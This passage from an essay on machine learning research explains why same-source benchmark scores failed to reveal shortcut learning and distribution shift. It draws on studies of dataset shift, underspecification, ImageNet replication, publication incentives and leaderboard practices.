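In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) suggested that he saw the glass as half empty while Friedman saw the same glass as half full. He agreed that there had been substantial advances and doubted only that they were as great in practice as people claimed. He also thought their experience differed. Friedman had cited science and engineering, while Hand worked on credit scoring and fraud, where populations change faster. He imagined that handwritten zip codes, by contrast, stay much the same from year to year.

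Stine had asked for more real examples of complicated models failing, and Hand explained why they would not settle the argument. If he showed a simple classifier beating a complicated one on a drifting population, a critic could build a still more complicated model that allowed for the drift and beat the simple one. But the critic would first have to know about the drift, and Hand was worried about people who use standard tools without knowing that anything is wrong.

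He also accepted that statisticians already had tools for most of these problems. Kalman filters can track a changing population. Models named after the economist James Heckman correct for a selective sample by adding an equation for how cases entered the sample. But he asked, "Even if such tools exist, how often are they applied?"

None of this advice would have helped much with the cows and camels. Hand's simple models and Friedman's heavier regularization both rely on coarse patterns lasting longer than fine ones, which is plausible for loan applicants. In the invented photographs, however, the background is the coarse pattern, so a modeller who insisted on simplicity could well end up with the background rule. A computer-vision researcher who read the whole exchange in 2006 would have learned a valuable distrust of the same-source test, but might also have wrongly concluded that the remedy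 was a simpler or more heavily regularized model.

### One problem under many names

Inconsistent terminology would also have made it harder for researchers to learn about distribution shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that nearly every author had a different name for it, including "concept drift", "changing environments", "contrast mining", "fracture points" and "fractures between data". They called the confusion "a disservice to the field" because it made literature searches difficult.

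The names don't all mean quite the same thing. Some describe a cause, some a kind of change, and some the effect of that change on a model.

| Name | Who used it | What it refers to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample selection bias | Econometricians, medical statisticians | A sample that over-represents some kinds of case |
| Reject inference | Credit scorers | Missing outcomes for applicants the lender turned down |
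| Population drift | Hand | Change over time in the people or things to be classified |
| Covariate shift | Shimodaira | A new mix of inputs, with the same right answer for each |
| Concept drift | Machine-learning researchers | A change in what the classes mean or how they relate to the inputs |
| Fractures between data | Machine-learning researchers | A classifier that works on one laboratory's data and fails on another's |
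| Dataset bias | Torralba and Efros | Systematic differences between image collections |
| Shortcut, Clever Hans behaviour | Deep-learning researchers | A model's reliance on an unintended cue |

Even a shared term could cause confusion, because researchers did not always define it the same way. Most authors used "covariate shift" as Shimodaira had, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues found another definition that required the probability of each label, for a given input, to change. Nitesh Chawla, one of that definition's two authors, was also a member of Moreno-Torres's team.

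Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed standard terms, but the same change in the data could still have two names. They used "covariate shift" only where the inputs determine the class, and "concept shift" for, among other things, a change in how the inputs look for each class where the class determines the inputs. Suppose somebody swaps the backgrounds of the cow and camel photographs. This is covariate shift if you think of a person looking at a picture and choosing a label, but it is concept shift, which they considered the hardest kind to deal with, if you think of the animal as the cause of the picture.

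Some researchers created the problem in their own experiments without naming it. Quantification is the task of estimating what share of a group belongs to each class, such as the share of reviews that are favourable. Researchers test quantification methods by deliberately varying these shares between training and test data, which is a form of distribution shift. Yet according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), until recently most papers on quantification hardly mentioned "shift" or "drift".

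Research on this problem remains scattered. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes separate lines of research on shortcuts, spurious correlations, Clever Hans behaviour and confounders, although all four concern essentially the same fault. Of the seven earlier surveys it compares, five cover only images, medical scans or language, and all seven are each organised around just one of these terms.

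### What researchers mean by "spurious"

To find out what machine-learning researchers had replaced the statisticians' causal definition with, Bell and Wang searched a database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers. They drew 200 at random and kept 49 after removing irrelevant and poor-quality ones. They added 16 papers that these often cited and developed a set of categories from the resulting 65. They then screened the other 513 and kept 222, for a total of 287.

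They found four common reasons for calling a correlation spurious. A paper could give more than one.

| Sense | The model should use only correlations that... | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalizability | hold on new data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the task | 53 | 18% |
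| Causal definition | reflect a causal relation | 12 | 4% |

The four senses agree about many cases. For example, a model that recognizes cows by the grass around them relies on something that is not part of a cow, is missing when the cow stands on a beach, and is not what a person would look at. But the senses can conflict with one another and with the causal definition. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the range of the tide helps to predict how bright the night will be. A statistician would call that correlation spurious, because changing the tide would not change the light. Someone who cares only about prediction on new data would not object to it, because the moon affects both in a very dependable way.

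The 4% figure is only limited evidence that machine-learning researchers did not know the causal definition. Bell and Wang counted how authors used a word in print, and an author can know the causal definition but have no use for it. They point out that machine-learning researchers usually work with a fixed sample and cannot intervene to see what causes what. Their search also selected papers by people who already cared about the problem, so it does not measure how many others had never thought about it.

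A researcher who calls a correlation spurious because it will not generalise has to say which new data they mean, and Bell and Wang found that few did. No model can work under every possible change, so without a stated target, nobody can say which cross-dataset test a model should pass.

### How much the separation explains

Machine-learning researchers had done a good deal of their own work on these risks, so separation from statistics does not fully explain why practice changed little. Hand's 2006 article cited a 1996 *Machine Learning* paper on concept drift and a 1998 special issue of the same journal.

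*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the 2009 book that gathered work on covariate shift, also came from within the field. In it, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues set out to drop the textbook assumption that training and test data have the same distribution. The contributors explained six kinds of shift, analysed when a classifier would still work under them, and presented algorithms for covariate shift. The book belonged to a series based on workshops at NIPS, which Breiman had named as the community's main meeting. Thomas Dietterich, whose insect classifier learned to recognise bubbles, was one of the two series editors.

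According to the book's description, the problem had received "relatively little attention in the machine learning community until recently". The separation between the fields may well explain part of the delay before the 2000s. After 2009, machine-learning researchers could find the theory within their own field, and computer-vision researchers had had the experiments of Ponce and colleagues since 2006. These were specialist works, and many people who trained classifiers may not have read them. In that case, the barrier lay as much between specialties within machine learning as between machine learning and statistics.

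Statisticians who built classifiers do not seem to have done better, although one would also expect them to. The evidence is mostly testimony from a few statisticians. Maindonald knew of no statistics textbook that discussed how to test predictions for new groups. Stine sympathised with Hand's article but doubted that many statisticians would change their practice after reading it. He noted that statisticians had been concerned about population drift for decades and had published methods for it in the 1960s and 1970s. Hand complained that people rarely built such methods into classifiers.

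The separation between the fields helps explain the problem's many names, its repeated rediscovery, and the lack of common advice taught to students of both subjects. It is a much less convincing explanation of why people who knew about the danger kept testing in the usual way. Hand suspected that it was easier to refine an existing classifier than to model how a sample had become distorted. He wrote that, as an academic, he too knew the pleasure of developing a method with "a slight edge over its competitors".

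## Why benchmark scores did not reveal the fault

Researchers usually demonstrated an advantage over other methods on a benchmark, which is a shared dataset, task and score used for comparison. The standard benchmark score comes from test data drawn from the same source as the training data, so a classifier could rely on a shortcut and still rank first. Even someone who knew about the general risk could conclude from a good score that a particular model had avoided it.

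### What the score measures

To make a benchmark, somebody collects examples, labels them and splits them at random into a training set and a test set. Researchers train their models on the training set and count the mistakes on the test set. They rank the models by the result and call the best score so far the state of the art.

MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from the 1990s, was built from a more demanding test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had taken its training digits from two thousand Census Bureau employees and its test digits from five hundred high-school students. According to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, the creators of MNIST shuffled the two groups together before making a new split. The training and test sets now contained the same mixture, so the score no longer showed how well a program trained only on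 the employees' digits would recognise the students'. The organisers of the PASCAL challenge removed a similar check in 2006, when they dropped their test on images from new sources.

A little algebra shows what a same-source test misses. Write *P* for the distribution of examples in the source and *R_P*(*f*) for the error rate of a rule *f* on it. The mistakes that *f* makes on *n* test examples give an estimate of *R_P*(*f*), with a typical chance error of √[*R_P*(*f*) × (1 − *R_P*(*f*)) / *n*]. It follows that

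if *R_P*(*f*) = *R_P*(*g*), then *f* and *g* get the same score, apart from chance.

This holds whatever the two error rates are on some other distribution *Q*, because *Q* appears nowhere in the calculation.

Take the invented cows and camels again, and suppose that somebody improves the shape rule from 93% to 95%. If a share *q* of the animals stand on their usual background, a rule's error rate is

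*q* × (error on usual backgrounds) + (1 − *q*) × (error on unusual backgrounds)

| Rule | Error on usual backgrounds | Error on unusual backgrounds | Total at *q* = 95% (the source) | Total at *q* = 50% | Total at *q* = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background | 0% | 100% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Improved shape | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The benchmark gives only the overall error rate on the source data, where the rules perform equally well. With 10,000 test photographs, the typical chance error is already about 0.2 percentage points. Testing on a million photographs would measure the 5% error rate more precisely, but the rules would still tie.

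In this example, a developer could find the fault without collecting new photographs. About 500 of the 10,000 test photographs show an animal on the other animal's usual background, and the background rule misclassifies all of them. But a benchmark reports one average, so the developer would have to suspect the background, sort the photographs by whether it is usual for the animal, and score the two groups separately. If the collection had no cows on sand and no camels on grass, *q* would be 100%, the second term would be zero, and sorting the photographs would not reveal the fault.

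### Why DARPA wanted a score

Funders first adopted benchmarks because they could not tell which artificial-intelligence researchers were making progress. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs the history from 45 interviews, archives and a database of 90,000 papers. From the 1960s the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, gave large grants to a few elite laboratories and asked for little in return. By the 1980s some of its program managers lacked the technical knowledge to assess the work, so they watched the "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" of speakers at project meetings.

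Speech recognition had an especially bad name. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985, with only a small budget, the DARPA program manager Allen Sears proposed a competition. Teams would build programs to transcribe recordings they had not heard before, and the one that got the most words right would win the grant. Everyone had to share their methods. (*Datasets* credits the idea to Charles Wayne, another program manager.)

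Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, between two programs. One, from a team at Carnegie Mellon University, recognised speech using rules the team had written. The other, from BBN Technologies, was a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that used recordings to estimate how likely each sequence of sounds and words was. The statistical model won narrowly. The next year Wayne invited five more teams, and the statistical model beat the rule-based system decisively.

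The result surprised everyone involved. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Counting correct words was a crude measure because it ignored whether a word mattered to the sentence, but it settled a disagreement that had persisted through years of argument.

Researchers had practical reasons to accept formal evaluation. One complained that it was "like being in first grade again", but money was scarce. Church (2017) called the idea "glamour-and-deceit-proof" in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, and wrote that no other sort of program could have won funding in America at the time. Church also recalled, in a passage that *Datasets* quotes, that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. According to a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS,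 2011), the contests began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud" and turned out to be a very good way for researchers to share techniques.

These origins help explain why the test missed shortcuts. Testing on unseen data protects a funder from researchers who exaggerate, or who tune a program to a few hand-picked demonstrations. But a program that relies on a shortcut can still score well, because the shortcut gives the right answers on the test examples. TIMIT, a speech dataset that DARPA funded in 1986, had 630 speakers. Most worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 92% were white. The training and test data both came from this group, so a program could do badly on other voices with little effect on its score.

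### How accuracy displaced other standards

For about two decades, accuracy was the most important standard but not the only one. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as test results. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that could learn from little data. Theorists such as Leslie Valiant and Vladimir Vapnik weighed accuracy against computing time or simplicity.

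Koch and Peterson found that tables of benchmark scores later largely replaced learning curves. Reviewers at the main conferences also came to expect state-of-the-art results. After AlexNet, a deep neural network, won the 2012 image-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points, papers on neural networks multiplied while work on rival methods stayed level.

The 2024 paper describes how benchmarking created the conditions for deep learning to become dominant. A revised version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes how each influenced the other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large neural networks excelled, and because those networks were so hard to interpret, researchers found it harder to judge them by other criteria.

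The second part of that argument matters more for shortcuts. A person can read a small decision tree and notice that it separates cows from camels by the colour green, but nobody can find such a rule by reading AlexNet's 60 million parameters. Church (2017), in another *Emerging trends* column, complained that people in the field had come to see this opacity as a feature, as if they no longer needed to discuss how a method works.

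But most of the standards that the field set aside in favor of accuracy would not have exposed the background rule. The rule is simple, runs quickly and needs few training examples, so it would have done well on those standards. Of the standards that Koch and Peterson discuss, only explainability would have given someone a good chance of catching it. A field that valued speed and simplicity as highly as accuracy could have missed shortcuts just as easily.

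### Fifty networks with the same score

In the original version of the cow and camel example, the background rule beat the shape rule by 95% to 93%. In the version above they tie. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguished these two situations in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. When the shortcut is the best rule for the source, a procedure that minimises error will select it every time, which they called a structural failure. They called a procedure underspecified when several rules are about equally good on the source, because nothing in the procedure then favours the right one and it may return any of them.

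To see how much this matters, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in the 2012 contest. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. They then tested every copy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, heavily distorted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

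| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The copies of the network scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on pixelated ones, so anyone who trained one network and published its ordinary score would not have known how well it handled pixelated photographs.

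The average drop in accuracy is more worrying than the spread between copies, though. Pixelation lowered the typical copy's accuracy by 56 percentage points, so even a copy with a lucky seed would have classified pixelated images poorly. On ObjectNet, whose photographs are closer to what a user might take, the copies differed only slightly more than on the standard test. Distorted pictures test whether a network is robust, which is not quite the same as testing whether it uses a particular shortcut.

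In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, a Google language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which the wording settled the answer but a stereotype about a profession might interfere. The correlation between each version's preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Versions with almost the same score therefore relied on stereotypes to quite different degrees.

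D'Amour and colleagues called it well documented that many rules can fit the same data, but they thought researchers had neglected what this meant for models in use. No one showed this explicitly with large networks until 2020, although repeating a training run with another seed requires only computing time and no new theory.

### Why benchmarks should have failed, and did not

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks, writing, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists the usual complaints, including that models exploit quirks of the data and that results do not transfer to the real world, and responds, "All of this is true." But researchers also made real progress, most of it by competing for better scores.

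Theory predicted that benchmarks would fail because researchers kept reusing the same test data. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 models, each of which is truly 80% accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the others. On 10,000 test pictures, most will score within half a percentage point of 80%, but the luckiest will score about 81.3%. If the researcher publishes that score, luck will look like progress. Duda and Hart warned against this in their 1973 textbook, calling it "training on the testing data", and the advice in a later textbook was to keep test data in a "vault". Machine-learning researchers instead put their test data online. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles.

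Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether this had happened by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took pictures from Flickr, from about the same years as the originals, and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on 10,000 of the new pictures.

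| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Most models lost 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, which Recht and colleagues equated with about five years of progress. They divided the loss into parts:

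loss = (effect of reusing the old test) + (difference between the old and new sources) + (chance)

Chance could account for only about one percentage point. If reuse were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had had longest to adapt to the old test. They lost slightly less. Across all the models,

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

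so an extra point on the old test was worth a little more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues could not exclude the possibility that reuse had cost every model about the same amount, but they thought a difference between the pictures was much more likely.

They supported this by making three versions of the new test from the same pool of Flickr images. The versions differed in how many workers had agreed that a picture showed its category. Models scored 2.1 percentage points higher than on the original test when the version used the pictures that the most workers had chosen, and 11.8 points lower when it matched the original's level of agreement. This detail of data cleaning moved the scores by 14 points, about as much as all the progress after AlexNet among the neural networks they tested.

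### What a stable ranking can hide

The study by Recht and colleagues is good evidence that years of competition on benchmarks had produced more than luck, but it is weak evidence for or against shortcuts. They took the new pictures from the same website and the same years as the old ones to keep the two sets similar. If ImageNet's cows stand on grass, so do the new cows, and a model that recognises cows by the grass will do well on both tests. The fall in accuracy on the new pictures does not prove that the models used shortcuts either, since a picture can also be harder because the animal is small or half hidden.

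If every model used the same shortcut, they would all do worse without it, but their ranking might well stay the same.

Hardt has stronger evidence from datasets that differ more. Researchers built ImageNot from messy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *Datasets* also cites work that found strong correlations between models' accuracy on data from their own source and on data from many shifted sources. Hardt therefore considers rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks.

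The ImageNot experiment is a convincing defence of using benchmarks to choose between methods. But it trained each design afresh, so it compared methods of making a classifier rather than particular trained models. A method can beat its rivals on two collections of pictures even if its models rely on grass in one and on something else in the other. Anyone using a particular trained model needs to know how often it will be wrong. PNASNet stayed near the top of the ranking in Recht and colleagues' test, but its error rate rose from 17% to 28%, even though the new pictures came from the same website as the originals.

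Large differences in benchmark score usually carry over to other data, but small ones may not, as Hand had argued in 2006. The ImageNet models of Recht and colleagues had scores ranging from 21% to 83%, and their ranking was stable. The 50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues compared were within a fraction of a percentage point of one another, and a copy's ordinary score barely predicted its score on distorted pictures.

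### What a score entitles people to conclude

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) apply validity theory to benchmarks in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. Psychologists developed this theory to decide what someone may conclude from a test score. An intelligence test, for example, directly measures only how many of its puzzles a person solved. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a researcher has to make three separate inferences to get from a score on ImageNet to the claim that computers are getting better at recognising images.

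| Inference | What the researcher concludes | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalization | The model will do as well on new examples from the same source | The test examples are independent of the model, drawn at random from one distribution, and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other datasets for related tasks | Performance holds up when the data, the exact task or the way of scoring changes |
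| Conceptualization | It is good at the task itself, such as image classification | The categories, pictures and scoring rule represent that task properly |

A model that classifies images by their background passes a test drawn from the same source as its training data but fails on images from other sources. A benchmark paper that reports only a same-source score provides no evidence about that second case.

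For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka found the first inference well supported, apart from some worry about reuse of the test data. The second failed for scores but held for rankings. The third was plausible within limits. By one estimate, about a fifth of the photographs could reasonably have more than one label, yet each has only one. The contest also let a model make five guesses, so the answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would count as correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

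Psychologists were writing about the validity of tests by 1955, so this is another problem that a different field had studied long before it arose in machine learning. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) found that many prominent benchmarks for current models are still presented with little emphasis on whether they measure what their creators say they measure.

However, researchers could test the second inference without a theory of validity. In 2011, Torralba and Efros tested it for object recognition using datasets that other groups had already published.

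## What conferences published and careers rewarded

Other researchers could have repeated Torralba and Efros's 2011 test on the same public datasets, but few did, perhaps because it could have hurt their careers. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at a handful of yearly conferences, where volunteer reviewers recommend which papers to accept. Accepted papers lead to jobs and promotions, and a bad result on a second dataset might get an otherwise acceptable paper rejected.

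### An invented author's decision

Suppose that a conference accepts 30% of submissions. An author has a classifier that sets a new state of the art on a benchmark, and is wondering whether to add a cross-dataset test. The author thinks there is an even chance that accuracy will collapse. If it does, and the paper admits it, reviewers will be half as likely to accept the paper. If accuracy holds up, they will treat the test as routine and the chance will stay at 30%. The expected chance of acceptance is then

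0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 15% = 22.5%

If the test also adds two weeks to a paper that takes twelve, the author finishes about 3.7 papers a year instead of 4.3 and can expect 0.8 acceptances a year instead of 1.3. Even ignoring the time, the author would break even only if a good result raised the chance of acceptance to 45%, which is unlikely when reviewers never asked for the test.

The author could also run the test privately and report it only if it goes well. Reviewers infer nothing from a missing test when hardly anyone reports one, so the author loses only the time spent running it.

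Now suppose the conference requires every author to report the test. It still has room for 30% of the papers, half of the models still collapse, and a collapse still halves a paper's chances. If *p* is the chance of acceptance for a paper whose model holds up,

0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × *p*/2 = 30%, so *p* = 40%.

| | Model holds up | Model collapses | Expected chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody tests | 30% | 30% | 30% |
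| One author tests and always reports | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
| One author tests and reports only good news | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone must report | 40% | 20% | 30% |

Under the rule, the average author loses only time. A model that holds up is twice as likely to be published as one that fails. This gives authors a reason to look for shortcuts and remove them, but no author can create that incentive alone.

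If nobody tests for shortcuts, authors do equally well whether or not their models rely on them. The shortcuts harm people who use the models on data from elsewhere, researchers who spend months building on the results, and competitors with better methods. In the cow and camel example, a researcher who submitted the shape rule, at 93%, would lose to one who submitted the background rule, at 95%.

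These figures are invented, and the result depends on reviewers penalizing an honest report of a collapse, which some might instead admire. The evidence about what the field rewarded is less direct.

### What highly cited papers praised

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the qualities that authors cite in favour of their own work. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and noted every quality that its authors presented as desirable.

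Of the 100 papers, 96% mentioned performance, 89% generalization, 88% building on past work, 85% quantitative evidence, 84% efficiency and 77% novelty. Authors mostly meant technical novelty, such as a new method or theorem. Very few recommended a paper because it applied an existing method to a new domain. Only two papers mentioned that the work might do harm.

The figure for generalization is weak evidence that researchers paid attention to shortcuts. Birhane and colleagues found that authors usually supported claims of generalization with good scores on several datasets or tasks, seldom justified their choice of these, and rarely gave evidence that the results would hold beyond them. Lipton and Steinhardt had pointed out in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that "generalization" can mean either doing well on test examples after learning from training examples or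 carrying over to another population or to the real world. The background rule generalizes almost perfectly in the first sense but fails in the second, so an author could sincerely praise a model's generalization without having run a cross-dataset test.

Pairs of annotators in Birhane and colleagues' study reached only moderate agreement on which values a given paper expressed, although they agreed well on which values were most common overall. The annotators would have missed a cross-dataset test described only in a paper's results section. Highly cited papers also show what researchers admired, but may not show what reviewers rejected.

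*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) also lists performance, novelty and generalizability among ten common values. Three researchers read 100 abstracts from across computer science for the study.

### The pull of familiar datasets

Authors also had reason to stick to datasets that reviewers would recognise. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how heavily researchers relied on a few such datasets. It analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition, using data from Papers With Code, a website that tracked which papers used which datasets.

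Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a task has *n* datasets, *x*ᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset *i*, and *x̄* is the average number of uses, then

*G* = [*n*/(*n* − 1)] × Σ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

where the sum runs over every *i* and *j*. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median task scored 0.60. A task with ten datasets would score exactly that if researchers used one of them 64 times and the other nine four times each.

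Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for each task's size and age. The trend was weaker in language research. Across all tasks, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

Researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks even when datasets built for their own task existed. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets were built specifically for that task, but researchers used a borrowed one 57.8% of the time. Only about 7% of image-generation papers used a dataset made for image generation.

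Koch gave a social reason for this in AIhub's interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). A researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but still need a widely recognised one to give the paper legitimacy. Koch also thought that most machine-learning researchers had already sensed the study's finding that they were overusing a few datasets.

Koch said in the same interview that the study assessed the risk of distorted progress but did not show that any distortion had occurred. Its figures on concentration begin in 2015, so they are little evidence about the years before deep learning took off. They also measure how often researchers used a dataset, not how they used it. A researcher who trains and tests on one dataset, then separately does the same on another, has not tested whether a model trained on one works on the other.

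### The low standing of data work

If no suitable second dataset exists, someone has to build one, and that brings little credit. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who built AI systems for purposes such as detecting cancer and landslides. They said that work on models brought prestige and that publishing it helped people get jobs. Improvements to data were hard to measure and seldom rewarded. The interviewees' university courses had mostly used small, clean datasets and hardly covered data collection.

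Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a data problem that causes growing trouble later. Some were plain distribution shifts. Models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed on images with small specks of dust. Someone working on clean energy trained a model on satellite data from the northeastern United States and could not use it in the intended region, where the terrain, clouds and pollution differed.

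Problems caused by changes in the physical world sometimes took two or three years to appear, and by then other people were relying on the system. An interviewee who worked on healthcare in West Africa said that when a model misses an eye disease, "you leave this person to go blind."

Sambasivan and colleagues recruited their interviewees partly through professional networks and personal contacts, so the 92% may not hold for AI developers in general. The interviews also suggest that conferences were not the only cause. Most interviewees worked at startups or large companies, were building systems for real use, and knew that data quality mattered, yet they still had these problems. Some of the pressure came from clients who expected "magic", and changing what conferences accept would not have removed it. Some developers responded by tuning their models to score well in demonstrations.

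### Complaints about rigour in 2018

By 2018 some well-known researchers were publicly complaining about the field's standards. In *Winner's Curse?*, Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) argued that results had improved faster than the rigour of the experiments behind them. They thought this had sometimes slowed progress and suggested that incentives were part of the problem.

Lipton and Steinhardt described a series of papers in which researchers credited their gains to complicated new network designs. Other researchers later showed that the gains came from more careful tuning of the models' settings, and that a design almost unchanged since 1997 did best when they tuned it equally well. Lipton and Steinhardt also cited a study of a test meant to measure how well programs understood news articles. Researchers found that a program could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence,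 and that only 2% required several. High scores were therefore poor evidence that a program could follow a whole article.

Lipton and Steinhardt also described how peer review encouraged such work. Reviewers valued technical novelty, and an experienced colleague once told Lipton that a paper needed more equations to impress them. Conferences usually judge a paper in a single round, so a reviewer who finds a flaw in a paper with strong results may accept it anyway, because rejection doesn't guarantee that the flaw will be fixed. The field had grown so quickly since about 2012 that many reviewers had little experience and others had too many papers to read.

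They recommended that authors check whether their results hold when the setup changes, ideally including the dataset. They also suggested that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done "a worse job". In the invented example, a reviewer would have been twice as likely to accept the paper if the author had left out the bad cross-dataset result.

Both papers are testimony from insiders who know how reviewing works but did not measure it. Lipton and Steinhardt called their account of the causes speculative and admitted that they had fallen into the same habits.

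### Leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

Some of the competition has since moved to chatbots. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that started in 2023, shows users two anonymous answers to a question, asks which is better, and ranks the models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

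If 27 versions were equally good, the highest-scoring one would still land about two standard deviations above their average by chance. Like the invented author, the companies could run a test and report the result only if it was good.

Singh and colleagues also showed how much a model can gain by training on data from the leaderboard. When they raised the share of such data in training from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on a test made from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of their experience submitting models.

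Researchers may distrust such rankings and use them anyway. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer-science researchers about leaderboards for language models. All eight were sceptical of the rankings, and seven knew that companies could tune models to a fixed benchmark. Yet Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight still used them as a rough guide.

All three researchers who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the state of the art. One called this "a tradition". The two who studied how people use computers felt no such pressure, nor did the two who worked on systems and privacy, where reviewers look for formal guarantees. This is the most direct evidence here that reviewers' expectations differ between fields, and that researchers may meet those expectations while doubting that the comparisons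 are a good measure.

But it comes from only eight people, all students or postdoctoral researchers, whom Sadeghi and colleagues recruited through one university department and its contacts. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that all eight used them.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argued in the ICML paper *Position* that reviewers still favour large, complicated systems and higher scores, and that negative results are therefore underreported. The paper is an argument for change and does not measure how many negative results go unreported.

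### Did the rewards cause the neglect?

These studies show fairly well what the field rewarded, but none measured whether the rewards stopped anyone from running a cross-dataset test. Researchers could investigate this by comparing acceptance rates for similar papers with and without a reported collapse in cross-dataset performance, or by checking what happened after a conference began to require the test.

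The rewards and the neglect could instead have a common cause. Perhaps most researchers believed that a good score on held-out data was enough. They would then have seen no need for a second test in their own papers and would have rewarded high scores when they reviewed other people's. In that case, changing the rules would have achieved little until researchers stopped believing that held-out scores were sufficient evidence.

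The evidence is also limited for the years before 2012. Sambasivan and colleagues did their interviews in 2020, and Koch and colleagues' figures on concentration start in 2015. Of the studies described here, only Birhane and colleagues' covers papers from before 2012, and only those from 2008 and 2009.

The field did publish criticism of its own methods. Torralba and Efros published their paper in 2011, and Koch and colleagues won a best-paper award at NeurIPS in 2021. But criticism of datasets used across the field can be a contribution in its own right, and a field could easily reward it while punishing an author who reports a failure of the method their own paper recommends.

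Rewards are still a plausible part of the explanation because, unlike ignorance, they can explain why people who knew about the problem carried on as before. The invented author leaves out the test because they know there is an even chance of a collapse.

### The case for the same rewards

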